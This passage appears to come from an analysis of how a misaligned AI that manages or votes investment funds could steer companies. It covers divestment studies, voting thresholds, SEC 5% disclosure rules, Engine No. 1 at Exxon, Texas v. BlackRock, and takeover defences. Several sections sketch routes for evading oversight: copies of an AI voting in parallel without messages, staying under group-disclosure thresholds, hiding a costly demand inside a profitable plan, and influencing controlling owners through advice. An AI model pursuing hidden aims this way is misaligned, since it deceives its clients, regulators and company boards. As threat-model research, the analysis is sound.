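Companies that need to sell shares to pay for their plans react more strongly to share prices. Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler found in *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003) that investment by the companies most dependent on new share issues was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent. In *Real Effects of Stock Underpricing* (2013), Harald Hau and Sandy Lai studied funds that lost heavily on bank shares during the financial crisis and had to sell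 other holdings. These sales pushed down the share prices of companies unconnected to the banks' losses. The companies whose shares fell furthest below their value then cut investment and jobs more than others in their industries. The effect on investment was concentrated among companies short of finance, which are also the companies an investor could influence most by directly refusing them new money.

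Managers can also lose their jobs when the share price is low, because the company becomes cheaper to take over. Alex Edmans, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang studied this in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012), again using sales by funds whose clients were withdrawing money. When a company's valuation fell from the upper to the lower quartile, its chance of receiving a takeover bid in a year rose by 7 percentage points, compared with a normal level of about 6%. Malcolm Wardlaw later showed that the usual measure of these forced sales also partly reflects ordinary changes in the share price, so the true effect may be smaller. An AI also couldn't choose the bidder, and a new owner might care even less about what the AI wanted.

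In Wang's model, the combined effect on the economy is modest. If the share-price shocks from money flowing in and out of funds were 43% less volatile, companies would issue shares at better times and capital would go to better uses, but productivity would rise by only 0.02%. Because this figure is an average over many companies and random flows, it is weak evidence about what a deliberate campaign could do to one company that needed to sell shares.

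Managers also own shares in their companies. A chief executive who holds $100 million in shares loses $5 million when the price falls by 5%, and may care more about that than about a small change in the company's cost of capital. But the allocator can threaten to sell only while it still holds the shares. After selling, it can still offer to buy again.

### What happened when investors shunned companies

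The campaign against apartheid is the best-known case of divestment. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found little sign that pressure on investors to sell had lowered the share prices of companies that did business in South Africa, even though large pension funds and universities took part. Other investors apparently bought the shares at close to the old price.

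Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies provide a longer test, because many pension funds and universities have avoided their shares for decades. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that these companies' shares returned about 3 percentage points a year more than those of similar companies. Some of the extra return may compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits, and some may reflect unusually high profits. Shunning may have raised these companies' cost of capital, but tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes.

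The strongest evidence that investors' preferences reach managers concerns climate change. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) uses companies' own statements about their cost of capital. Until 2016, companies with good and bad environmental ratings reported about the same cost of capital. After that, the greener companies reported one that was lower by 1 percentage point on average, and by 2 points in 2023. Some large energy companies also began to use a cost of capital about 1 point lower for divisions such as renewable power than for oil and gas.

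A gap of 1 point is far larger than a boycott should produce in Berk and van Binsbergen's model. By one count, sustainable funds now manage about a quarter of the world's professionally managed money. If they all shunned the targeted companies, the formula would give a gap of only 0.07 points. The gap between companies did closely track the amount of money in sustainable funds, with a correlation of 0.95, but two quantities that both rise for several years will be highly correlated whatever the cause. Governments also adopted climate policies and subsidies over the same period, which made polluting companies riskier. Gormsen and colleagues don't try to say which cause was responsible.

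Their figures also record what managers believe capital costs, which can differ from the return investors require. Gormsen and Huber found large differences between companies' own estimates and those based on standard theory, and suspect that the views of managers and analysts partly explain this. An AI that wrote analysts' reports might therefore change a company's plans without selling any shares, by persuading managers that the company's capital had become expensive.

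### Models in which a minority is enough

Other models give much lower thresholds than 80%. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), by Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner, models polluting companies that can win back the investors who shun them by paying to clean up. A company reforms if the rise in its share price is worth more than the cost. With realistic figures, the first companies reform when green investors hold a little over 20% of capital.

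Their threshold depends on how much the concession costs, and an AI might ask for an inexpensive one. Suppose it wants the $200 billion company to buy computing services from a particular supplier, at an extra cost of $50 million. If 2% of capital shuns the company, the formula for a single company gives an extra return of only 0.0016 percentage points. At a dividend yield of 4%, this lowers the share price by 0.04%, or about $80 million in total market value. That is more than the extra cost, so shareholders would gain if the company gave in, even though no factory would be affected.

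But managers would never notice such a small effect, because it is about one-sixtieth of an ordinary day's price movement. The AI, or the copies of it that manage the 2%, would therefore have to tell them what it wanted and convince them that it would buy the shares again if they agreed. The boycott would then be an open demand, which the company could refuse, publish or report to the AI's clients.

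*Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (Ewers, Donges et al., 2019) found that 10–20% of investors could be enough to make a fossil fuel company's share price collapse. In the paper's simulation, investors gradually come to believe, partly by talking to each other, that governments will soon restrict carbon emissions. Once convinced, ordinary investors sell because they expect losses, but they can change their minds if unconvinced investors earn more. Socially responsible investors never return after they become convinced and sell.

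At first the share price barely moves, because unconvinced investors buy everything on offer. Eventually too few of them have money left, and the price drops without warning. The responsible investors matter because they sustain the belief while others waver, but people who expect a loss do most of the selling.

The low threshold therefore requires a believable prediction of future losses that spreads faster than investors change their portfolios. When beliefs spread slowly, the company keeps extracting fuel and its price stays up. The simulation also has only one fossil fuel company, and investors' expectations make the policy itself more likely. An AI that merely disliked a healthy company would have to invent such a prediction, and the company's next results would tend to disprove it. But if many funds used the same AI model, a change in its assessment of a company could reach all of them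 at once, rather than spreading slowly from person to person as the simulation assumes.

### When pressure makes a company behave worse

Even a boycott that does raise a company's cost of capital may have the opposite of its intended effect. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) measured how companies' greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of output changed when finance became cheaper or more expensive for them. The dirtiest fifth of companies became cleaner when finance was cheap and dirtier when it was expensive. The cleanest fifth hardly changed, because they had little pollution to cut. The average company in the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the average company in the cleanest.

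Hartzmark and Shue contrast the insurer Travelers with the building-materials company Martin Marietta, whose emissions per dollar of revenue are about 1,000 times higher. Cheaper finance can't make an insurer much cleaner. Martin Marietta had spent money on cleaner production, but it might go back to older methods that bring in cash sooner if it had to worry about surviving the next year. A higher cost of capital makes distant profits worth less today, so it favours projects that pay quickly.

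To get enough data, Hartzmark and Shue used many kinds of changes in financing conditions, such as shocks to a whole industry, and assumed that companies would respond to a boycott in the same way. A boycott could still reduce pollution overall, by shrinking dirty companies or by rewarding those that improve. But they found that sustainable funds mostly rewarded percentage cuts in pollution, which favoured companies that were already clean.

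The same effect would help a misaligned AI with some aims and hinder it with others. If the AI wanted a company to abandon a ten-year research programme that might expose the AI, a low share price would push managers towards doing so. If it wanted the company to build data centres that take years to pay off, it would have to keep the price high. In either case, the managers would see only the price and might respond by cutting something the AI had no interest in.

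## Votes, board seats and pressure on management

An allocator that wants a company to change may do better by keeping its shares than by selling them, because selling gives up the votes. Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Shareholders usually can't order managers to build or close a factory, but directors who may lose their seats have a reason to listen to shareholders.

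### What each form of pressure requires

The table covers a typical large American company where each share has one vote. Founders who hold shares with extra votes can ignore most of these methods.

| Method | Shares needed | Support needed from others | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks | No legal minimum, but managers make time for large holders | None | Usually nothing |
| Voting against a director | One share | Over half the votes cast, and the board may still keep the director | Funds publish their votes once a year |
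| Shareholder proposal | $25,000 of shares held for a year, or $2,000 for three years | Over half the votes cast, though the result is usually only advice | The proposal goes to all shareholders |
| Contest for board seats | One share in principle, usually far more | More votes than the company's own candidates | The whole campaign |
| Outright control | Over half the votes, or fewer if many holders don't vote | None | The stake, and usually an offer to other holders |

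An allocator with fewer than half the votes needs allies for everything except private talks. Suppose holders of a fraction T of the shares vote, and the allocator owns a fraction v. To win a majority, it needs this fraction of the other votes:

(T/2 − v) ÷ (T − v)

The $100 billion fund from earlier could own 3.3% of a $200 billion company. If 80% of the shares were voted, the fund would need 48% of the other votes to win a majority. A holder with 10% of the shares would need 43%, and one with 30% would need 20%.

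### The 5% rule

American law requires investors to disclose any stake above 5% of a listed company. Those who want to change or influence control of the company must file a long form, Schedule 13D, within five business days, describing their plans. Those with no such intention can file a much shorter form, Schedule 13G (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). Managers of index funds own more than 5% of hundreds of companies, so losing the short form would be costly for them.

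In February 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed what a holder can do while using the short form. A manager could still discuss its views with a company, but might have to switch to the long form if it pressed for a specific change, for instance by making its votes for directors depend on it. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily cut back their meetings with companies. Investors later began sending agendas in advance and stating that they weren't seeking control, according to Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026).

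In September 2026, SEC staff slightly relaxed their guidance on which investors can file the short-form Schedule 13G. Meetings that the company requests are now less likely to count against an investor's eligibility. Investors can also share their views on an issue with someone who is campaigning for votes without losing eligibility for that alone, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage*.

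These rules depend on someone at the firm knowing why it owns the shares. An officer who signs the short form certifies that the firm isn't trying to influence control of the company. If a misaligned AI had chosen the shares to gain that influence, the officer would unknowingly sign a false statement.

The threshold also applies to each investor separately, unless several investors act together as a group. Thirty funds with 1% each could hold 30% of a company, and none would have to file either form. If all thirty used the same AI model, regulators would have trouble deciding whether they were a group, because the funds themselves would not have agreed on anything. But large managers report their American shareholdings every quarter, so a regulator that knew which funds used the model could add up their stakes.

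### When voting works better than selling

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling shares when some investors care about more than profit. In the model, a company can spend d to prevent pollution that does harm h to the public. Each investor gives other people's gains and losses a weight λ, where 0 means complete selfishness and 1 means valuing others as much as oneself.

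A person who owns the whole company pays the whole cost, and so prevents the pollution only if λh is greater than d. If r investors each own an equal part, each votes for prevention when

λ · [h − (1 − 1/r) · d] > d/r

The left side is the benefit to everyone else, minus the cost to the other shareholders, multiplied by the investor's concern for them. The right side is the investor's own loss, which is close to zero when there are very many shareholders. Anyone with a λ above zero then votes for prevention whenever h is greater than d, which is also when prevention is best for society. Prevention therefore wins in those cases if a majority of investors care even slightly about others. If most investors have a λ of exactly zero, they vote against anything that costs them money, and prevention loses.

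Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to burn a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The pollution did about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have favoured it only if λ, the weight they gave to harm to others relative to their own losses, was above about 0.01. This calculation is hypothetical, since nothing shows that the family took part in the decision. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American market would have lost 19 cents from incineration.

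In the model, selling is less effective than voting when many investors care about pollution, because selfish investors buy the cheaper shares. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies stop polluting, according to *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's summary of their paper. Selling also costs each investor something and achieves little, so at realistic values of λ nobody sells unless the pollution is extremely harmful. But when most investors are selfish, selling is more effective than voting, because a committed minority can at least lower the share price without majority support.

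The model understates how hard it is for shareholders to influence a company by voting. It assumes a binding vote on a single question, but most real shareholder proposals are advisory, and somebody has to pay for the campaign. A founder with a majority of the votes can also defeat any proposal.

### What an AI could ask for

Other shareholders have no reason to care about a misaligned AI's aim (λ = 0 in the model), so they will reject any demand they expect to lose money on. An AI with a minority stake therefore has to make its demand look profitable or combine it with something the other shareholders already want.

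Suppose the AI finds a reorganisation that would add 1%, or $2 billion, to the value of the $200 billion company. It could nominate directors who favour both the reorganisation and the computing supplier that costs $50 million more than its rivals. Shareholders would still gain $1.95 billion, so they should vote for the AI's candidates, and a more valuable business idea would let the AI ask for larger concessions.

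Demands that do serious damage are much harder to hide this way. If the AI wanted the company to close a research programme worth $10 billion, it would need a very good plan to make up for the loss, or a convincing false argument against the programme. The managers know the programme better than outsiders do, and in a contest they would hire bankers and lawyers to attack the AI's case. The new directors would also have their own views and legal duties to the company, and they might drop the AI's supplier once they saw its prices.

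The AI would need fewer allies if copies of it cast the votes of many funds. Suppose each copy values its aim at B dollars, and its fund owns a fraction s of a company. If the copy votes as though its vote decides the result, it supports a measure that costs the company d when

B > s · d

If a measure would cost a company $19 million, a fund with 20% of the shares would lose $3.8 million, while a fund with 0.1% would lose $19,000. Many copies of an AI with small stakes might therefore back a measure that one large holder would reject. Coordinating would also be easier in a vote than in trading, because every shareholder answers the same question by the same date. The copies wouldn't need to send each other messages or guess how much money the others controlled. But somebody would still have to get the measure onto the ballot, and the copies would need authority to vote the shares.

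### Activist hedge funds

Activist hedge funds buy stakes in companies to change them, so their record shows what a minority shareholder can achieve. Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and colleagues examined about 1,000 American campaigns from 2001 to 2006 in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008). The median stake was 6.3% when first disclosed and 9.1% at its peak. The funds got all or part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases, although only about 13% of campaigns reached a formal contest for votes. Afterwards, the companies paid more cash to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often.

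This success rate is weak evidence of how often unpopular demands would succeed, because the funds chose companies they thought they could improve and asked for things other shareholders expected to profit from. Share prices rose by about 7% around the announcement of a campaign. The targets were also mostly small. A 6.3% stake in the $200 billion company would cost $12.6 billion, nearly twice what the $100 billion fund could invest in it under its tracking-error limit.

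Researchers disagree about whether the gains from hedge fund activism last. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang, found no sign of a later decline over five years. *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019), by Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure, found that the positive returns came mainly from the smallest companies. Whether the changes were profitable matters less for influence than whether companies changed their decisions, and the evidence that they did is fairly strong.

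Activism has since become more common. Barclays counted 255 campaigns worldwide in 2025, a record. Even activists who own a lot of shares still lose when large funds side with management. In 2024 Nelson Peltz's firm, Trian, sought two seats on Disney's board with about 1.8% of the shares and won neither.

### Engine No. 1 and Exxon

Three years earlier, Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with less than $250 million, had done far better with a stake about one-ninetieth as large. It owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, worth roughly $50 million. At the annual meeting on 26 May 2021, it won two of the 12 seats on Exxon's board, and a count on 2 June confirmed a third, according to Everything PR News' *Engine No. 1 vs Exxon* (2026).

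The fund, Engine No. 1, argued that Exxon needed a credible plan for a world that burns less oil. It also complained that Exxon's shares had returned less over ten years than those of comparable oil companies, as NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) describes, so shareholders who cared only about profit had a reason to support it. Large pension funds backed the campaign, and the main proxy advisers (firms that advise investors on how to vote) recommended at least some of its candidates. Fortune (2021) reported that the result depended on Exxon's largest shareholders, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Those three managers together owned about 20% of Exxon, a thousand times as much as Engine No. 1, and all three voted for some of the fund's candidates.

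Some of the pressure came from the managers' own clients. Pension funds in Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors concerned about climate risk, urged managers to take tougher positions, according to the SEC's later report on the campaign. A congressional report, as described by Stocktwits, alleges that the coalition organised clients of BlackRock and State Street to threaten to withdraw contracts worth billions of dollars. If this partisan allegation is true, clients can influence companies through a manager without directly owning any shares.

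Exxon's business changed less than its board did. In late 2024 the company increased its planned spending on lower-emission businesses to as much as $30 billion, then cut the plan by a third a year later. It also bought the shale company Pioneer for about $60 billion, and its oil and gas production rose from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024. The new directors may have made Exxon more careful with money, but their effect is hard to separate from that of high oil prices after 2021.

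Exxon also became more hostile to shareholder campaigns. In 2024 it sued two investors over a climate proposal and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal, according to Labaton's *Exxon Proxy Statement Lawsuit May Chill Investor ESG Proposals* (2024). In 2025 it let small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares with management. As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025) opposed the program.

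Regulators reacted more slowly. *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* (Prentice and Kerber, 2026) reported that the SEC decided in October 2026, after a year-long investigation, not to bring charges over the campaign, but warned large shareholders to check their disclosure duties before the 2027 season of annual meetings. According to its report, belonging to a group that promotes rival directors at a particular company could count against a manager that uses the short form. A small fund could still start a campaign like Engine No. 1's, but large managers would be more cautious about joining.

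### The three largest index managers

BlackRock manages more than $15 trillion (Bernd, 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*), much of it in index funds. Vanguard and State Street run the other very large index fund families. The three firms hold such large stakes in so many companies that they are the best existing test of what a dominant allocator of capital can do with its votes.

Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated the voting power of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019). In 2017 the three together owned an average of 20.5% of each S&P 500 company, which gave them about 25% of the votes cast because many small shareholders don't vote. Bebchuk and Hirst projected that this share would reach 34% in about ten years and 41% in about twenty. Index funds have continued to grow, so the share today is probably between a quarter and a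 third. With 25% of the votes cast, the three would need to persuade a third of the other voters to win a majority vote.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have mostly used their votes to support management, and they have little staff time for each company. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst counted 45 people in BlackRock's team for voting and talking to companies, 21 in Vanguard's and 12 in State Street's. Each team was responsible for more than 11,000 companies. An AI wouldn't be limited by staff time, and might make these firms much more demanding shareholders.

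Political pressure also affects how asset managers vote. Broccardo and colleagues note that shareholders gave majority support to 20% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, up from 3% in 2016. By 2024, the world's largest shareholders had largely stopped supporting such proposals. BlackRock supported 47% of them in 2021 and 4% in 2024, when Vanguard supported none. BlackRock said that recent proposals were too prescriptive or unlikely to benefit shareholders. Republican politicians had also spent those years attacking the managers and withdrawing state money from them. It is unclear how much each of these reasons contributed.

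### Whether common owners soften competition

The three managers might influence companies without asking for anything. An investor who owns shares in two rival airlines gains little when one takes passengers from the other, so executives who want to please such shareholders may compete less.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They assume that an airline's managers care about a rival's profits to the extent that their own shareholders do. If shareholder i owns a fraction βᵢⱼ of airline j and βᵢₖ of airline k, and votes match shares, the weight that j gives to a dollar of k's profit is

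Σᵢ βᵢⱼ βᵢₖ ÷ Σᵢ βᵢⱼ²

Suppose one manager owns 20% of airlines A and B, another investor owns 20% of A alone, and all other holdings are tiny. A then gives B's profit a weight of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5. Azar and colleagues combined these weights with market shares on each American route and found that ticket prices were about 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Prices also rose on routes where BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival manager, Barclays Global Investors, increased common ownership.

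The formula can exaggerate an investor's power. If the second large investor sold its 20% stake to thousands of small shareholders, the weight would rise from 0.5 to almost 1. Under the formula, A's managers would then care almost as much about B's profits as about A's, because of a shareholder with only a fifth of the votes.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the measure of common ownership was linked to prices because it includes the airlines' market shares, not because of who owned the airlines. Market shares and prices both change when demand changes, so the link could appear even if ownership had no effect. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent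 with companies ignoring common ownership than with companies acting on it.

It is also unclear how common ownership would raise ticket prices, since fund managers don't set them. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), by Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues, proposes that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance when its shareholders also own its competitors. If so, shareholders could soften competition merely by not demanding stronger incentives. The evidence that common ownership raises prices is weak. Even if the effect is real, it comes from the ordinary pursuit of profit, so it doesn't show that an allocator could get companies to serve an aim that costs shareholders money.

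### Texas v. BlackRock

A group of Republican-led states makes a more direct accusation in a lawsuit that Texas filed in November 2024. The states allege that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street agreed to use their shares to make coal companies produce less. They say the managers joined climate initiatives, then met coal executives and voted against directors to press for lower production.

The figures are in *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. The three managers together owned 25–34% of each of seven of the nine coal companies in the case, and 8% and 11% of the other two. Between 2019 and 2022 the companies' output fell by 18–19% in the markets at issue, while average prices rose by 21–25%. Privately owned mining companies in one of those markets, the South Powder River Basin, increased their output.

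The managers asked the judge to dismiss the case. In August 2025 the judge let the states' main claims proceed. American antitrust law exempts people who buy shares only as an investment, but the judge held that they lose the exemption if they use the shares to reduce competition. The judge also cited an old Supreme Court case in which du Pont had influence over another company with a 23% stake, partly because the remaining shares were spread among many owners. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the managers caused the fall in output.

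The managers' lawyers told the court that the managers had not tried to influence the coal companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025). BlackRock says output fell because power stations had been using less coal for years, according to Law360's case timeline, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

Falling demand alone would normally lower prices, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the pandemic disrupted mining in 2020, and expensive natural gas pushed up coal prices in 2021 and 2022. The higher output of private companies fits the states' account, since the managers had no votes in those companies. It also suggests that pressure on listed companies would have moved some production to companies the managers couldn't influence.

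Vanguard settled in February 2026, agreeing to pay $29.5 million, withdraw from climate commitments and stop using the threat of divestment to change companies' behaviour (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Vanguard Settles on ESG*, 2026). BlackRock and State Street did not settle, and in May 2026 they were asking the judge to remove claims about retail electricity prices. Texas may change its position, because Nathan Johnson, the Democrat who won November's election for state attorney general, intends to review all the lawsuits of the outgoing Republican, Ken Paxton (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*, 2026).

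If the states are right, three asset managers with about 30% of the votes changed the output of an industry. They were sued even though they had announced their aim publicly and many other investors shared it. A misaligned AI that used its shares in the same way would have to avoid public commitments, which would lower its risk of being sued but also make it harder to find allies.

### Who casts the votes

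An AI that chooses a fund's shares may have no say over how the fund votes them, because many investment managers leave voting to separate staff. Large clients with their own accounts can also keep the right to vote. The right to vote at a meeting normally belongs to whoever owns the shares on a record date some weeks earlier. A fund that lends shares to short sellers gives up the votes until it gets the shares back.

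Clients now make more of the voting decisions themselves. BlackRock lets many of its clients choose a voting policy. Vanguard's settlement requires it to offer fund investors a choice of voting policies, including one that follows management's recommendations, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Vanguard Settles States’ Coal Stock Manipulation Complaint for $29.5M*. An AI in charge of Vanguard's own voting would therefore have fewer votes to cast.

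An AI that chose which shares an asset manager bought, but didn't vote them, could still influence shareholder votes. Asset managers publish their voting policies, so the AI could buy shares in companies where its firm was likely to vote the way the AI wanted. This would give the firm more votes to cast for that outcome, even though the AI couldn't change the policy.

An AI that voted shares without choosing them would have more influence. It could cast the votes of index funds, which hold a company's shares as long as the company stays in the index, so it wouldn't have to justify buying them or worry about tracking error. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced outside proxy advisers for its American votes with an in-house AI tool, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. People at JPMorgan remain responsible for the votes, but they rely partly on the tool's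 analysis of the companies.

Advice alone can move many votes. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen estimated in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016) that a negative recommendation from ISS, the largest proxy adviser, reduced support in votes on executive pay by about 25 percentage points. Paul Rose found that 114 institutions voted in 2020 exactly as ISS or its main rival, Glass Lewis, recommended. An AI that wrote such recommendations could influence thousands of elections without managing any money. But companies and rival advisers could see its advice and look for a pattern across many votes.

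## How companies protect themselves from shareholders

Engine No. 1 was able to win board seats at ExxonMobil because each Exxon share has one vote and every director faces election each year. Many companies lack one or both of these conditions, so a campaign there can fail even if most outside investors support it.

### Shares with extra votes

Founders who want to sell most of a company without losing control often keep a class of shares with extra votes. Suppose each founder share has k votes, each public share has one, and founder shares make up a fraction f of the company. The founders have a majority when

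k · f > 1 − f, so f > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

With ten votes per founder share, a common ratio, the founders need 1/11 of the company, or just over 9%, to hold half the votes. The software company Navan planned 30 votes per share for its 2025 listing, according to the research firm Renaissance Capital. At that ratio, founders need about 3.2% of the company.

Founders are hard to outvote even without a majority of the votes. If a founder owns 5% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder has 50 of every 145 votes. Opponents then need more than 76% of the remaining votes to win.

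In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.6% of Meta, nearly all of it in shares that carry ten votes each, which gave him about 61% of the votes. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but the proposals have failed, even though most of the votes Zuckerberg didn't control were in favour. A misaligned AI that controlled every other share in Meta couldn't elect any directors without his support.

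Shares with unequal votes are becoming more common among newly listed companies. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), a long-running count by a finance professor at the University of Florida, reports that 37 of the 90 companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had them, or 41%, compared with about 10% since 1980. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

Past returns give investors little reason to insist on equal voting rights. Ritter finds that shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights returned about 19 percentage points more than those of similar listed companies over their first three years, while shares in technology companies with equal voting rights returned 2 points less. The unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns, because the founders of the most promising companies are probably best able to demand extra votes.

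### Controlling families, foundations and states

Outside the United States and Britain, large companies usually have an owner who can decide most votes. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), by Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, examined the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies and found that 64% had a shareholder with at least 20% of the votes. Families controlled 30% of the companies and states controlled 18%. *Corporate Control around the World* (2020), by Gur Aminadav and Elias Papaioannou, found that family and state control was still widespread between 2004 and 2012, among both large and small companies.

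Some families control companies with less of their own money by owning them through other companies. A family with 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a manufacturer controls the manufacturer, but has a claim on only 26% of its profits. A third 51% stake in the chain would cut that to 13%.

A controlling owner can act much faster than an outside investor. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, the foundation disagreed with the board over how quickly the board should change, and the chair and six other directors agreed to leave. An outside investor with 28% of the shares in a company with one vote per share would have needed other shareholders' support first.

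Governments can also block a company's decisions without owning much of it. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain plant closures and a move of the headquarters. Even an AI that directed all of a company's ordinary shares could not override such a veto.

### Staggered boards and poison pills

A company with a staggered board elects only some of its directors each year, usually a third. An investor who wins every seat up for election still needs two annual meetings to replace a majority, and shareholders normally can't remove directors early without proving misconduct. To take control of such a board, a misaligned AI would have to keep its stake, its clients and its allies for more than a year.

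A poison pill makes it expensive to own more than a set fraction of a company, often between 10% and 20%. If a buyer passes that level without the board's consent, all the other shareholders may buy new shares at a discount. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and a buyer reaches 15%. If the others buy one new share at $50 for each share they own, the company issues 85 million shares, and the buyer's stake falls to

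15 ÷ 185 ≈ 8.1%

The company is now worth $10 billion plus $4.25 billion of new cash, or $77 a share, so the buyer has lost about $345 million. Hardly anyone triggers a poison pill deliberately. A board can usually adopt one in a day without asking shareholders, so most companies don't need to adopt one until a buyer appears.

A 15% pill wouldn't affect the $100 billion fund from earlier, whose tracking-error limit caps its stake in a $200 billion company at 3.3%. It could affect many funds that use the same AI, but only if the pill counts their shares together. In 2020 the pipeline company Williams adopted a pill with a 5% trigger that treated investors as a group if they knowingly acted in parallel towards a common goal, even without an agreement. A Delaware court struck it down in 2021 because the board had no specific threat to justify such a broad restriction. A pill meant to cover copies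 of an AI would need similar wording, and a board would need evidence that the copies were working towards the same goal.

Shareholders can still elect directors who will cancel a poison pill, so pills work best with a staggered board. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile takeover bids from 1996 to 2000. Targets with an effective staggered board stayed independent 61% of the time, compared with 34% for other targets.

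### Directors' discretion and limits on lawsuits

American courts rarely overrule a business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. In 1989 the directors of Time went ahead with buying Warner even though Paramount had offered Time's shareholders a high cash price for their shares. Delaware's highest court held that directors don't have to give up a long-term plan for a quick gain.

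Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have even more freedom. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Neither the statute nor the courts explain how to strike that balance, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

This discretion can also help an AI that already has the board's support. If directors paid an extra $50 million to use the AI's favoured computing supplier, they could cite reliability or security, and other shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit.

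Recent state laws make shareholder lawsuits harder. Since May 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla, which had moved its legal home to Texas, adopted the 3% minimum within days, when a stake that size was worth about $30 billion. Delaware changed its law in March 2025 to protect more deals between companies and their controlling shareholders from legal challenge and to limit which internal records shareholders can demand.

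Another Texas law lets some companies require anyone making a shareholder proposal to have held $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes for six months, and to canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes. A large fund could easily meet the $1 million requirement, so the rule mainly stops small investors. That could still hinder an AI, because small investors often start the campaigns that large funds later support.

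### How long the defences hold

Evidence on how long these protections last is mixed. Air Products spent a year trying to buy Airgas, another industrial gas company, which had both a poison pill and a staggered board. Air Products won three seats on Airgas's board in 2010, but its nominees then agreed with the other directors that the offer was too low. A court upheld the pill, and Air Products gave up. Airgas stayed independent for five more years, then sold itself to Air Liquide for about twice what Air Products had offered.

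Twitter's board adopted a poison pill in April 2022 after Elon Musk offered to buy the company. Ten days later, once the financing was in place, the board agreed to sell to Musk. A pill gives directors time and bargaining power, but they can cancel it if they like the offer.

Shareholders have also persuaded many companies to drop their defences. About 60% of S&P 500 companies had staggered boards in the early 2000s, and only about a tenth do now. Investors with small stakes proposed many of these changes, and large asset managers voted for them. Unequal voting rights are harder to remove because the people who benefit from them can usually veto the change, though some companies set a date or event that ends the extra votes.

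A controlling holder can also sell its control to someone else. The Redstone family's company, National Amusements, owned about 77% of the voting shares in the media group Paramount, but only about a tenth of its total equity. In 2025 a group led by the film company Skydance bought National Amusements for $2.4 billion and so gained control of Paramount. A buyer seeking a majority of an ordinary company would have to deal with thousands of shareholders.

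These defences also don't protect a company from advisers whom its controlling shareholder trusts. A misaligned AI that advised a founder, a family office or a foundation's trustees could influence a company without owning a share. If they followed its advice, outside shareholders who noticed a problem could not outvote them. Control also passes to heirs and successors, who may rely on different advisers or need to sell shares to raise cash. A founder who has borrowed against shares may have to sell some of them if the price falls, and could lose their voting majority.

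### Companies that pay for their own investment

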